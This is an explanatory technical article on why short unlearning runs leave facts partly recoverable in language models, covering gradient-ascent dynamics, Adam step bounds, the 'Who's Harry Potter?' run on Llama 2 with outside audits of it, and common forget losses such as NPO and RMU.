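# Why short unlearning runs leave facts partly recoverable in language models

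## What an unlearning run does and how its length is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen part of its training data. For large language models, the usual technique is a short extra round of training, called an *unlearning run*, that makes the model less likely to produce chosen text. These runs often last only a few dozen or a few hundred updates of the model's weights, and afterwards the model may still give some of the facts the run was meant to remove. More training might remove them, but they might also remain because of how the training objective works or because the model learned some facts more firmly than others.

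A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose a model has learned that the father of Ilse Varga, an invented novelist, was a beekeeper. After the words "Her father was a", it gives "beekeeper" a probability close to one. That probability comes from billions of weights that also produce every other sentence, so nobody can remove the fact by deleting a single entry.

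People want facts removed from language models because attackers can extract personal information, copyrighted material exposes the provider to lawsuits, and some knowledge helps with malicious activity (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*). Privacy law is another reason, since the European GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act both let people request the deletion of their data.

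The direct way to remove data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. This works by definition, but training a modern language model costs far too much to repeat for each deletion request. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE* that requests also keep arriving. The GDPR gives a company 30 days to act on each one, so two requests made 31 days apart cannot share a single retraining. This is why researchers are interested in approximate methods, which adjust the existing model instead.

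An unlearning run uses two sets of text examples, a *forget set* that it should remove from the model and a *retain set* on which the model's answers should not change. The ideal result is the *retrained reference model*, a model trained from scratch without the forget set.

Training such a reference is practical only on a small scale. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned existing models on all of them. The forget set is 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the reference is the same starting model fine-tuned on the others. MUSE does the same with BBC articles published after the release of its starting model, Llama 2 7B, and with the Harry Potter books, using a model whose original training data left them out. "From the start" therefore means from a finished base model, and the target facts come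 from a brief fine-tuning. Facts that a model saw repeatedly in its original training may well behave differently, so results on these benchmarks may not apply to them.

### The training objective

Most unlearning runs minimise a sum of two terms, which Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, write in the general form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

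Here θ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss falls as the forget-set text becomes less likely. The retain loss rises as the model's behaviour on the retain set drifts from the original, and λ sets how much that drift counts. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss on retained examples or a measure of the distance between the new model's probabilities and the original model's.

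The simplest forget loss is the average log-probability of the forget-set answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where x is a question or opening passage, y is the text that follows it in the forget set, and π is the probability that the model assigns. Ordinary training minimises the same quantity with a minus sign in front. Lowering this one means climbing the ordinary loss, which is why the method goes by the name *gradient ascent*.

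The slope of log p with respect to the logit of the target token is 1 − p. When the model gives "beekeeper" a probability of 0.99, the slope is 0.01, and when the probability has fallen to 0.01, the slope is 0.99. Gradient ascent therefore pushes weakly on a fact to which the model assigns high probability and at nearly full strength on text that is already improbable, so the improbable tokens dominate the update in a batch that mixes both. The loss also has no floor, because log p can keep falling towards minus infinity. Di Gennaro and colleagues note that the objective includes no stopping point and doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. Later methods change the forget loss to address this. NPO and SimNPO push less on text that has already become unlikely, and RMU acts on the model's internal activations.

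### Steps, epochs and how far the weights can move

At each training *step*, the program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which each weight should change) and updates the weights once. An *epoch* is one pass through the forget set, so the number of steps per epoch depends on the sizes of the forget set and the batch. Maini and colleagues ran five epochs with batches of 32. A forget set covering twenty authors has 400 questions, which gives 12.5 steps per epoch and about 62 steps in all. One covering two authors has 40 questions, which gives about six steps in all. Both runs train on each fact five times, but the twenty-author run updates the weights ten times as many times.

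The size of each update depends on the learning rate, and here the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, makes the arithmetic simple. Nearly all language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, m, and a running average of its square, v, and changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

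where η is the learning rate, the hats mark a correction for the first few steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all gradients grow a thousandfold, the numerator and the denominator grow together and the update stays the same. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, concluded that the learning rate itself approximately bounds each step. The *training budget* of a run is then roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. A run of 120 steps at 0.000001 moves any one weight by about 0.00012 at most. The 62 steps on TOFU used a learning rate of 0.00001, which gives a ceiling of about 0.0006: half the steps and five times the room.

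A weight can move much less than this bound, or more. It gets near the bound only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. With random signs, 120 steps would move it about 11 learning rates from its starting value instead of 120. Many runs also warm up, starting below the full learning rate, which lowers the total further. But a single update can exceed the learning rate when large gradients follow many steps of very small ones, because v reacts more slowly than m. Kingma and Ba's limit for that case, about 3.2 learning rates under Adam's default settings, is too low. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, built a gradient history that reached 6.57 and proved a limit of 10 for long runs. They expect updates to stay near one learning rate in ordinary training, though they did not measure this.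 For a short run their formula gives a tighter limit, about 3.4 at step 120 with a fresh optimizer, so even a contrived sequence of gradients could not move a weight by more than about 0.0004 in the example above. AdamW's weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but the effect is negligible for weights of ordinary size.

Across five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Miahi and Belilovsky found a median weight size between about 0.010 and 0.018. A movement of 0.00012 is about one percent of that. Even within such a small limit, a run can change the model's answers considerably, because billions of weights can move together in the direction that changes the target most. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after two epochs. On the largest TOFU forget set, two epochs is about 25 steps, in which each weight can move at most 0.00025.

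Rounding can further reduce how far the weights move. Models usually compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight tends to disappear. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004, or 40 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction. Many training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes add up until they cross the threshold. A program that keeps only the BF16 weights loses each small change permanently, so a short run at a low learning rate could leave most weights unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky studied this rounding in reinforcement learning, but it works the same way in unlearning.

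Step counts from two papers are hard to compare without the learning rates, which scale how much each step changes the model. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 on MUSE. *EvoMU* (2026) used 0.0005 on the news articles and 0.001 on the books, which are 50 and 100 times higher.

Even the product of steps and learning rate is a misleading measure when the run trains LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. Adam's bound holds for the entries of B and A, but not directly for the effective weights. The change in an effective weight is a sum of products of those entries, and its size depends on the scale, the number of columns in B (the rank) and the starting values in A. With a rank of 8, a scale of 2, starting values of 0.01 in A and the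 usual zeros in B, an effective weight can have moved by about 0.00002 after 120 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. That is a sixth of the figure for full fine-tuning, though other settings could put it above that figure. The starting values also matter in practice. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports much more efficient unlearning on TOFU with adapters whose starting values were specially chosen by its method.

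### Why the runs are short

Unlearning runs are kept short partly to save computation. A run that took as long as retraining would have no purpose, and Maini and colleagues require the computation to grow only in proportion to the forget set. But a single run takes little computation. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, tried about 2,400 settings on models of up to 7 billion parameters in roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, an average of less than one GPU-hour each. More of the computation goes into searching for good settings and testing the saved versions of the model.

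Collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or ability outside the forget set, is the tighter limit. When Lee and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on the MUSE news articles, the score on forget-set questions fell from 63.9 to 0.0 out of 100, and the score on retain-set questions fell from 55.2 to 0.0. *GROM* (2026) reports the same drop to zero on the retain set. Adding a retain term that held the model's predictions close to the original kept the retain-set score at 44.8, but the forget-set score fell only to 50.2. Better tuning has not removed this trade-off. In Shkabrii and colleagues' search, every method lost at least a third of its utility on this test before it answered the forget-set questions as poorly as the reference did.

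The damage starts with knowledge closely related to the target. When Maini and colleagues removed ten invented authors from Llama 2 7B, scores on the other invented authors dropped sharply, scores on real authors dropped less, and scores on general world facts hardly changed. Researchers often use this kind of damage to decide when to stop. Lee and colleagues ended a run at the first epoch in which its retain-set score fell below the reference model's, or after ten epochs if it never did. On the books dataset, the original model's score of 66.9 was already below the reference model's 74.5, so their stated rule would end almost any run after one epoch.

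### Measuring what is left

The most common measure of a model's answers is *ROUGE-L recall*. It takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the correct answer and the model's answer, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the number of words in the correct answer. The score ranges from 0 to 1. If the correct answer is "Her father was a beekeeper", the wrong answer "Her father was a dentist" scores 0.8 because four of the five words match, while the correct one-word answer "beekeeper" scores only 0.2. Averaging over many questions reduces this problem somewhat, but a model that never learned the facts can still score well above zero. Llama 2 7B scored 0.364 on TOFU before training on its invented authors and 0.985 afterwards. For passages that a model repeats word for word, MUSE uses a variant called ROUGE-L F1, which also penalises extra words.

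To measure the *probability of the correct answer*, Maini and colleagues take the probability that the model assigns to the whole correct answer and raise it to the power of one over the answer's length in tokens, so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long. This measure can disagree with ROUGE, which scores the generated text, because test answers usually come from greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely token. If "beekeeper" falls from 0.99 to 0.40 and no other word exceeds 0.10, the greedy answer stays correct. If "dentist" then rises to 0.41, the greedy answer is wrong every time, but a user who samples from the model's probabilities still gets "beekeeper" in four answers out of ten.

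Researchers also measure collateral damage by testing accuracy on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. Shkabrii and colleagues lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on questions about hazardous cybersecurity from 53.0 to 27.6 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its MMLU accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Such a test can miss damage to knowledge close to the target. In another experiment by the same group, the goal was to remove the occupations of invented people from a model while keeping their university majors. RMU lowered accuracy on the majors from 99 to 19 percent, a loss that general-knowledge questions could not reveal.

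All measures of generated answers concern *residual recall*, the target facts that the model still states correctly after unlearning. *Residual knowledge* includes any target information that remains in the weights, whether or not ordinary questions bring it out. Suppose that after unlearning, the model answers "a dentist" whenever it is asked about Ilse Varga's father, so its residual recall on that question is zero. After fine-tuning on facts about other novelists, with no mention of Varga, it answers "a beekeeper" again. The new training could not have taught it that fact, so the fact must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

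Researchers can also search for residual knowledge without changing the model. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the next token from the model's internal activations on the retain set, then applied it to the forget set. Because the probe was never trained on the forgotten facts, it cannot have learned them itself. It recovered different amounts after different unlearning methods, even though they had matched the methods as closely as they could for apparent forgetting. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes the same gap between a model's outputs and its internal representations. However, a successful probe does not prove that the model would ever state the fact.

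A correct answer also doesn't always prove that knowledge survived. In TOFU, GPT-4 chose each author's name to fit a birthplace, a gender and a year of birth, so a model that was never trained on the author can often infer something from the name alone. On MUSE, the retrained reference model still scores 33.1 on questions about the forgotten news articles and 28.9 on those about the books. Part of that is due to shared wording, as in the dentist example, and part may be due to good guesses. When Shkabrii and colleagues asked a reference model about the parents of an author who wasn't in its training data, it fluently answered that they were a doctor and a military officer, when they were actually a florist and a game developer.

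A score of zero can therefore mean that the run went too far. Lee and colleagues use the term over-unlearning for when a model assigns the forgotten text such an abnormally low probability that an outsider can tell it was in the training data. The better target is the reference model's score. Qiu and colleagues observe that nobody can afford to produce that reference for facts from a large model's original training. Experiments on such facts therefore have to estimate in some other way how many answers a model without them would get right.

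## The 2023 Harry Potter run: 120 steps on Llama 2

One of the most closely examined unlearning runs targeted the Harry Potter books. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B for about half an hour on four GPUs, compared with the more than 184,000 GPU-hours Meta had used to train the model originally. They reported that the run erased the model's ability to recall Harry Potter content and hardly changed its scores on general benchmarks. They also published the model and invited others to look for traces of the books, and several groups found some.

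Unlike TOFU's invented authors, Harry Potter was part of Llama 2's original training data, probably through the books themselves and many web pages about them. So no reference model retrained without that data exists to show how Llama 2 should answer after unlearning.

### How the method works

Eldan and Russinovich got poor results from gradient ascent and gave two reasons. First, most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. In the text "Hello. My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly makes the model worse at handling the phrase "my name is". Second, when the model does draw on the books, making one answer less likely makes another from the same story more likely. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", it would answer "Hermione" instead of "Ron".

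They therefore replaced each word the model was trained to predict with the word that a model with no knowledge of the books would predict next. They call this word the *generic prediction*, and they combined two ways of finding it.

The first way begins by training the model further on the books. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on the forget set. The result, which they call the *reinforced model*, tends to continue even neutral passages with Harry Potter material. Words whose logits are higher in this copy than in the original probably come from the books, and the following formula lowers them:

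$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\right).$$

Each v is the list of logits for the next token, from either the original model (baseline) or the reinforced one. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a word whose logit fell in the reinforced model keeps its original logit. The constant α sets the size of the penalty, and Eldan and Russinovich used 5. Suppose the original model, after "Harry Potter went back to class, where he saw", gives "Ron" a logit of 10 and "that" a logit of 8, while the reinforced model gives them 11 and 7.5. The formula lowers "Ron" to 5 and leaves "that" at 8, so "that" becomes the generic prediction.

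The formula fails in two situations. Sometimes the original model gives "Ron" a slightly higher probability than "Hermione" where the books have "Hermione". The extra training then raises "Hermione" and lowers "Ron", so the formula lowers the score of "Hermione" and "Ron" remains the top prediction. In other passages, the characters' names already lead the original model to give the next word in the text a probability close to 1. Extra training can hardly raise it further, so the formula subtracts little.

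The second way uses a dictionary. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the books and asked it to list expressions peculiar to them, each with a neutral substitute. The resulting dictionary has about 1,500 terms. "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball" and "Harry" becomes "Jon". A program translates each passage with this dictionary and runs the original model on the result. The model's predictions then show how it would continue a similar story about unfamiliar characters.

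The program combines the two methods when it creates the training data. For each block of 512 tokens, it computes the original model's logits on the translated text and the reinforced model's logits on the untranslated text. It applies the formula to both sets of logits, with those from the translated text as the baseline, and takes the highest-scoring token at each position as the label. The original model then trains on the untranslated text with these labels. In one published example, a passage mentions Hermione and Ron, and the label is "Jack" where the book has "Harry" and "gaze" where the characters point their "wands".

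Translating names this way can produce contradictions. In a sentence such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the second "Harry" would get the label "Jon", and in early tests the model learned to write such inconsistent sentences. To address this, Eldan and Russinovich left dictionary terms out of the loss after their first appearance in a block and lowered the logits of substitutes that had already appeared.

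Training towards a label differs from gradient ascent in two ways that matter for a short run. The loss has a minimum of zero, which it approaches as the probability of the label approaches one. Each step also pushes an old answer down in proportion to its current probability, so the push is strong at the start, when gradient ascent is weak. The run has no separate retain set, but many of the labels are ordinary words that the original model predicted, which probably helps preserve its general language ability.

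### How many steps the run took

The forget set contained 2.1 million tokens from the books and another million from synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. Eldan and Russinovich describe two epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001, with a batch size of 8 and 16 gradient accumulation steps. The program adds up the gradients of 16 batches before each weight update, so with 512 tokens per sequence, one update step covers 8 × 16 × 512 = 65,536 tokens.

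These settings do not match the reported number of steps. At 65,536 tokens per step, one pass over 3.1 million tokens takes about 47 steps and two passes take about 95. But Eldan and Russinovich report results up to step 120, which would be about two and a half passes, and write that roughly 150 steps are enough, which would be more than three.

The model's Hugging Face page lists 120 steps and "4M tokens". If the forget set had four million tokens, two passes would take 122 steps, close to the listed 120. But if four million is the total for the whole run, each step covered only about 33,000 tokens, half of what the stated settings give. It is also unclear which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) is the final one, because the benchmark scores that the paper and the web page give for the finished model are identical to those in the paper's column for step 80.

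The unlearning run could change a weight by only about 0.00012, since it took 120 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. To strengthen the model's knowledge of the books, Eldan and Russinovich trained the reinforced model for three epochs at three times that learning rate, which allows a larger change of about 0.0004.

### The familiarity scores

Eldan and Russinovich built two *familiarity scores* to track the run's progress. For the completion score, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts, each based on a 300-word passage drawn at random from the books. The model continued each prompt, and GPT-4 graded the continuation from 0 to 3. A 3 means the continuation contains a name or detail unique to Harry Potter that was not in the prompt. A 2 means it contains typical themes, such as wizards, that the prompt did not hint at, and a 1 means it could be a lucky guess. Only the top two grades count, and a 3 counts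 five times as much as a 2.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) recomputed this score in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They gave 1 point for each grade of 3 and 0.2 points for each grade of 2, then divided the total by the number of prompts. A score of 0.007 is therefore about 2 points over 300 prompts, which could come from two clear leaks or ten vague ones.

The probability score uses 30 prompts and does not depend on a grader. For each prompt, Eldan and Russinovich sorted the likely next tokens by hand into those specific to the books and those that would suit any story. The score is the total probability of the book-specific tokens, averaged over the prompts.

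The completion score is a rough measure. The original model scores only 0.290, although Eldan and Russinovich describe its knowledge of the books as very thorough, so many of the prompts reveal little even when the knowledge is intact. They also found GPT-4 inaccurate as a grader and checked the final model's answers by hand. Because they chose their settings using GPT-4's judgements, new prompts might have given a less favourable result.

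The score can also fall without any unlearning. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) instructed Llama 2 7B before each prompt to answer as if it had never known the books. This halved the score without changing any weights, although 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's run lowered it more.

### What happened at each checkpoint

Eldan and Russinovich measured both scores every 20 steps. They also published next-token probabilities for several individual prompts. The table shows five of these prompts, each with the original model's most likely answer. If an answer is longer than one token, the table gives the probability of its first token.

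| Measure | Step 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, completion | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, probability | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| "Harry Potter studies": magic | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.183 | 0.178 | 0.076 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| The place of his scar: forehead | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.259 | 0.208 | 0.190 |
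| The professor in the tower: Dumbledore | 0.719 | 0.126 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The goblins' bank: Gringotts | 0.755 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pictures in wizard newspapers: moving | 0.461 | 0.111 | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

Most of the fall in both scores comes in the first 20 steps, when the completion score drops by 86 percent. In those steps, the probability of "Gringotts" falls by 98 percent, but that of "magic" falls by only 2 percent. Stopping the run at step 20 because the average looked good would have left the link between Harry Potter and magic almost intact. Even at step 60, when the completion score is down by 94 percent, the probability of "magic" has fallen by only a fifth.

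"Harry Potter studies" is one of the 30 prompts behind the probability score. The average of 0.012 at step 60 implies a total of about 0.36, and "magic" alone would supply 0.178, or about half. The average for the other prompts would therefore be even lower. But the published figures don't fully agree. Eldan and Russinovich list the scar prompt as another example from the same set, and its 0.359 for "forehead" plus the 0.178 for "magic" comes to 0.537, well above 0.36. Perhaps they classed "forehead" as a word that would suit any story and left it out of the score.

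"Who's Harry Potter?" does not explain why the prediction "magic" lasted so long. The dictionary may be part of the reason. It changes names but keeps the setting, so the translated books are still about a boy at a school for wizards, and "house-elves", for example, become "magic servants". A model that continues such a story could easily predict "magic" again, and training on that label would then reinforce the link the run was meant to break.

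For the scar prompt, "forehead" is still the most likely continuation at step 60, but "hand" overtakes it by step 80. Greedy decoding gives "hand" from then on, but "forehead" has a probability of 0.19 at step 120, so it would come up in about one sampled answer out of five. A model that had never trained on the books would likely also give "forehead" some of that probability, since a forehead is a natural place for a scar.

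Even a zero in the table does not prove that a word is gone, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. For the professor prompt, the probabilities of the original model's two listed tokens, the beginnings of "Dumbledore" and "McGonagall", add up to exactly 1.0000. The published tables therefore seem to leave out unlikely tokens and rescale the rest. If so, 0.0000 means only that a token had become too unlikely to be listed.

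Scores on the general benchmarks declined slowly throughout. Between step 0 and step 120, accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and from 0.440 to 0.414 on ARC-challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Over the last 40 steps, the completion score did not improve further and accuracy dropped slightly more on every benchmark, but the probability of "magic" also fell from 0.076 to nearly zero.

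### Which ingredient did the work

Eldan and Russinovich also tested the two ingredients separately. With the reinforced model alone, the completion score "never dropped by more than a factor of 0.3" under any of the many settings they tried, which presumably means a fall of less than a third. The model still answered basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are" correctly. Changing the settings did not make up for labels that too often still pointed to the books, so this failure came from the objective rather than the training budget.

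The dictionary alone could lower the score as far as the full method did, but it did more damage to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, was 0.61, compared with 0.657 for the full method at step 120. On ARC-easy, the simpler set of science questions, it was 0.70 instead of 0.724. The dictionary therefore seems to account for most of the removal, while the reinforced model reduces the damage to other abilities.

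They also ran the full method on the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5, after adding the books to its training data. They describe the results as very similar but give no figures. Later groups have repeated the method on other models.

### The leaks the authors found

A few answers still showed knowledge of the series. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed "Hogwarts School for Magic" first, attributing it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. It also correctly supplied "Mudblood" to complete a sentence asking for the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents.

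Eldan and Russinovich point out that people could learn these things from Wikipedia without reading the books. They suspect the leaks remained because the forget set left out parts of the Harry Potter world outside the books, such as merchandise and the theme park. They could not check this because they had no access to Llama 2's training data.

This explanation is plausible for facts about a theme park, but it fits the two examples less well, because both words appear in the books and "Hogwarts" has its own entry in the dictionary. The form of the question may explain the difference. The run changed what the model predicts in the middle of a story, and a request for a list of schools doesn't resemble a story.

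Whether such answers count as failures depends on the goal. Eldan and Russinovich set out to imitate a model retrained without the forget set. Such a model would still have trained on encyclopedia articles and news reports about Harry Potter, so it should be able to name Hogwarts. According to the Hugging Face page, though, almost all knowledge of the series is gone, including what the model learned from sources such as Wikipedia. Outside researchers have mostly tested the model against this stricter claim.

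### What outside audits found

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looked for facts that the run had barely affected. Their own measure averages the log-probabilities of the least likely 20 percent of tokens in a text. If the original and unlearned models give a text nearly the same value, the run probably did little to make the model forget it. From 1,000 questions about Harry Potter written by GPT-4, they selected the 103 whose values differed by no more than about 15 percent between the two models, and sampled 20 answers to each.

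The average ROUGE-L recall was 0.23 on the selected questions and 0.10 on the others. ROUGE scores also rise with shared wording, so these averages do not measure the share of facts that survived. Shi and colleagues give no score for the original model on the same questions, so it is unclear how much the run reduced recall.

The model still correctly answered that Hedwig is a white owl, that Hagrid's giant spider is called Aragog and that "Accio" is the spell for summoning objects. It also correctly answered that a dragon guards a treasure, which a model could guess, but it could hardly guess the name Aragog.

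Shi and colleagues also tested longer passages. They cut the first four books into about 1,000 chunks and used the same measure to select 188 that the run seemed to have missed. The model received the first 200 words of each chunk and continued the story. For 10 of the 188, GPT-4 rated the similarity to the real plot at 4 or more out of 5. However, a model can guess a good deal of what comes next from 200 words. Testing a model that had never trained on the books would have shown how often guesses score as high.

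Several of the correct answers came with a false source. One answer correctly described "Alohomora" as a spell that opens doors but placed it in a "Magic for Good" series by John G. Hartness. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, saw the same pattern in a test of ten prompts. He asked twice what a muggle is. One answer pointed to a nonexistent "Harry Harris" series, and the other correctly described a person without magic but named Terry Pratchett as the author of Harry Potter. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, a blog post with the same title as their paper, Eldan and Russinovich describe such inventions as a trait of Llama 2 itself, which tends to make up an answer when it lacks one.

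In the "Mudblood" leak, Eldan and Russinovich gave the model the definition and it supplied the word. When Shostack gave it the word and asked for the definition, it described a creature with powers of light and dark magic in one answer and a low-level video game character in another. The link between the word and its definition was therefore available in only one direction.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) reports a more recent test, which used greedy decoding so that anyone could reproduce the answers. When asked for the magical sport played on broomsticks, the model answered "Quaffle" and placed it in Pratchett's Discworld novels. In the Harry Potter books, the sport is Quidditch and the Quaffle is one of the balls. The familiarity grader would probably give this answer the full 3 points because the word is unique to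 Harry Potter, even though the answer is wrong. A familiarity score therefore measures how much Harry Potter vocabulary survives more directly than it measures how many facts survive.

Lynch and colleagues, who tested the model most thoroughly, measured a completion score of 0.09, 77 percent below the original model's. Eldan and Russinovich reported a 98 percent drop, from 0.290 to 0.007. Thaker and colleagues suggest that outside measurements may differ from the original ones because they used a different version of GPT-4 as the grader. Lynch and colleagues could also raise the score somewhat with other kinds of prompts, such as ones that began with a short summary of the series. The unlearned model still scored below the original in these tests, so the run had an effect beyond the exact prompts Eldan and Russinovich used.

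Trivia questions gave a very different result. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,239 of them and asked each in two formats. When the models chose between answers A and B, which they could do without using any Harry Potter vocabulary, the unlearned model scored close to the original. When they wrote a short answer, it did slightly better than the original. Lynch and colleagues argue that the familiarity score overstates how well this method works, because the method trains the model to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary and the score counts that vocabulary.

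That argument does not explain the short answers, however, because naming Harry's owl requires the word "Hedwig". The form of the task may matter more, since the run trained the model on continuous text rather than on questions with answers. It is also odd that a run meant to remove facts improved recall of them. The two models may have phrased their answers differently, or GPT-4 may have graded them unevenly.

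They also trained probes on the models' internal activations to tell the right answer from the wrong one. On easy questions, the probes worked equally well on the original and unlearned models, but the wrong answer often had little to do with Harry Potter, so a probe could succeed by recognising the topic. The hard questions are better evidence of remaining knowledge of specific facts, and on those the probes did only slightly worse on the unlearned model.

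Lynch and colleagues also fine-tuned both the original and the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books. The unlearned model's familiarity score rose close to the original model's score before this training. Some of the gain must come from the new text itself, which contains many of the names that the score counts. After fine-tuning, the original model still scored higher than the unlearned one.

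All of these audits tested one finished model, without comparing it to earlier checkpoints or a model trained for more steps. They therefore cannot show whether a fact survived because it needed another 100 steps or because the training labels never covered it. A longer run would also have weakened the model's knowledge of related topics, which the general benchmarks hardly measure. Lynch and colleagues found that familiarity had dropped for four of five related topics, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

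## How fast different methods lower recall, and when they stop

TOFU and MUSE are better than the Harry Potter model for studying what more training would remove, because both come with a retrained reference model and researchers have run many methods on them. How much a run removes depends on the forget loss, which determines how much each step lowers recall of a fact, and on the rule that ends the run.

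### Four common forget losses

*Gradient difference* adds a retain term to gradient ascent. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -\,\ell(\text{forget set}) + \ell(\text{retain set}),$$

where ℓ is the ordinary training loss.

*NPO* (negative preference optimization) comes from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats each forget-set answer as a rejected one and leaves out the preferred one:

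$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta r)\right], \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here θ₀ is the original weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The log ratio r starts at zero and becomes negative as the answer becomes less likely than in the original model. The constant β controls how soon the method slows down.

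*SimNPO* drops the comparison with the original model and uses the average log-probability per token instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)\right],$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The full version also has a constant margin inside the sigmoid, omitted here. Both NPO and SimNPO usually run with a retain term.

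*RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the activations h inside the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,u\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\theta_0}\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the activations on forget-set text towards a random direction u, scaled by a constant c. The second keeps the activations on retained text where they were. Usually only a few layers are trained. For example, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) updated layers 5 to 7 of Llama 3 8B.

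### How the push changes as a fact weakens

Because gradient ascent pushes on a token of probability p with a strength of only 1 − p, it starts slowly on facts with a high probability. A simplified calculation shows how slowly. Suppose that the other logits stay fixed and the learning rate is small and constant, and measure training in units in which a full-strength push lowers the logit by 1. The training needed to bring the probability from p₀ down to p₁ is then

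$$T = (m_0 - m_1) + \left(e^{m_0} - e^{m_1}\right), \qquad m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Lowering the probability from 0.99 to 0.90 takes about 92 units. Getting from there to 0.50 takes another 10, and from 0.50 to 0.01 takes fewer than 6. After 80 units, "beekeeper" would still have a probability of about 0.95, so the fact would look untouched. After 108 units, a third more training, the probability would be near 0.01 and the fact would be almost gone.

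The starting probability matters just as much. A token that starts at 0.999 needs about 1,000 units to fall to 0.50, ten times as many as one that starts at 0.99. Greedy decoding gives the same answer in both cases, so testing with it before unlearning would not show which fact will last longer.

Real runs are less extreme because Adam's rescaling partly makes up for a weak start, and because tokens share weights, so lowering one token's probability can lower others. But the imbalance between tokens in the same batch remains.

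Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, tracked this process on TOFU with Llama 2 7B over five epochs, or about 60 steps. At each step, they took the dot product of the unlearning loss gradient and the ordinary loss gradient on a set of text. A negative value means that the next update will make the model worse on that text. For gradient ascent, the values were most negative between steps 20 and 40, and about as negative for other data as for the forget set. Later values were close to zero because most of the damage had already happened. Weak gradients at the start would produce this pattern, but a learning rate that warms up over the first epoch, as is common on TOFU, would also delay the damage.

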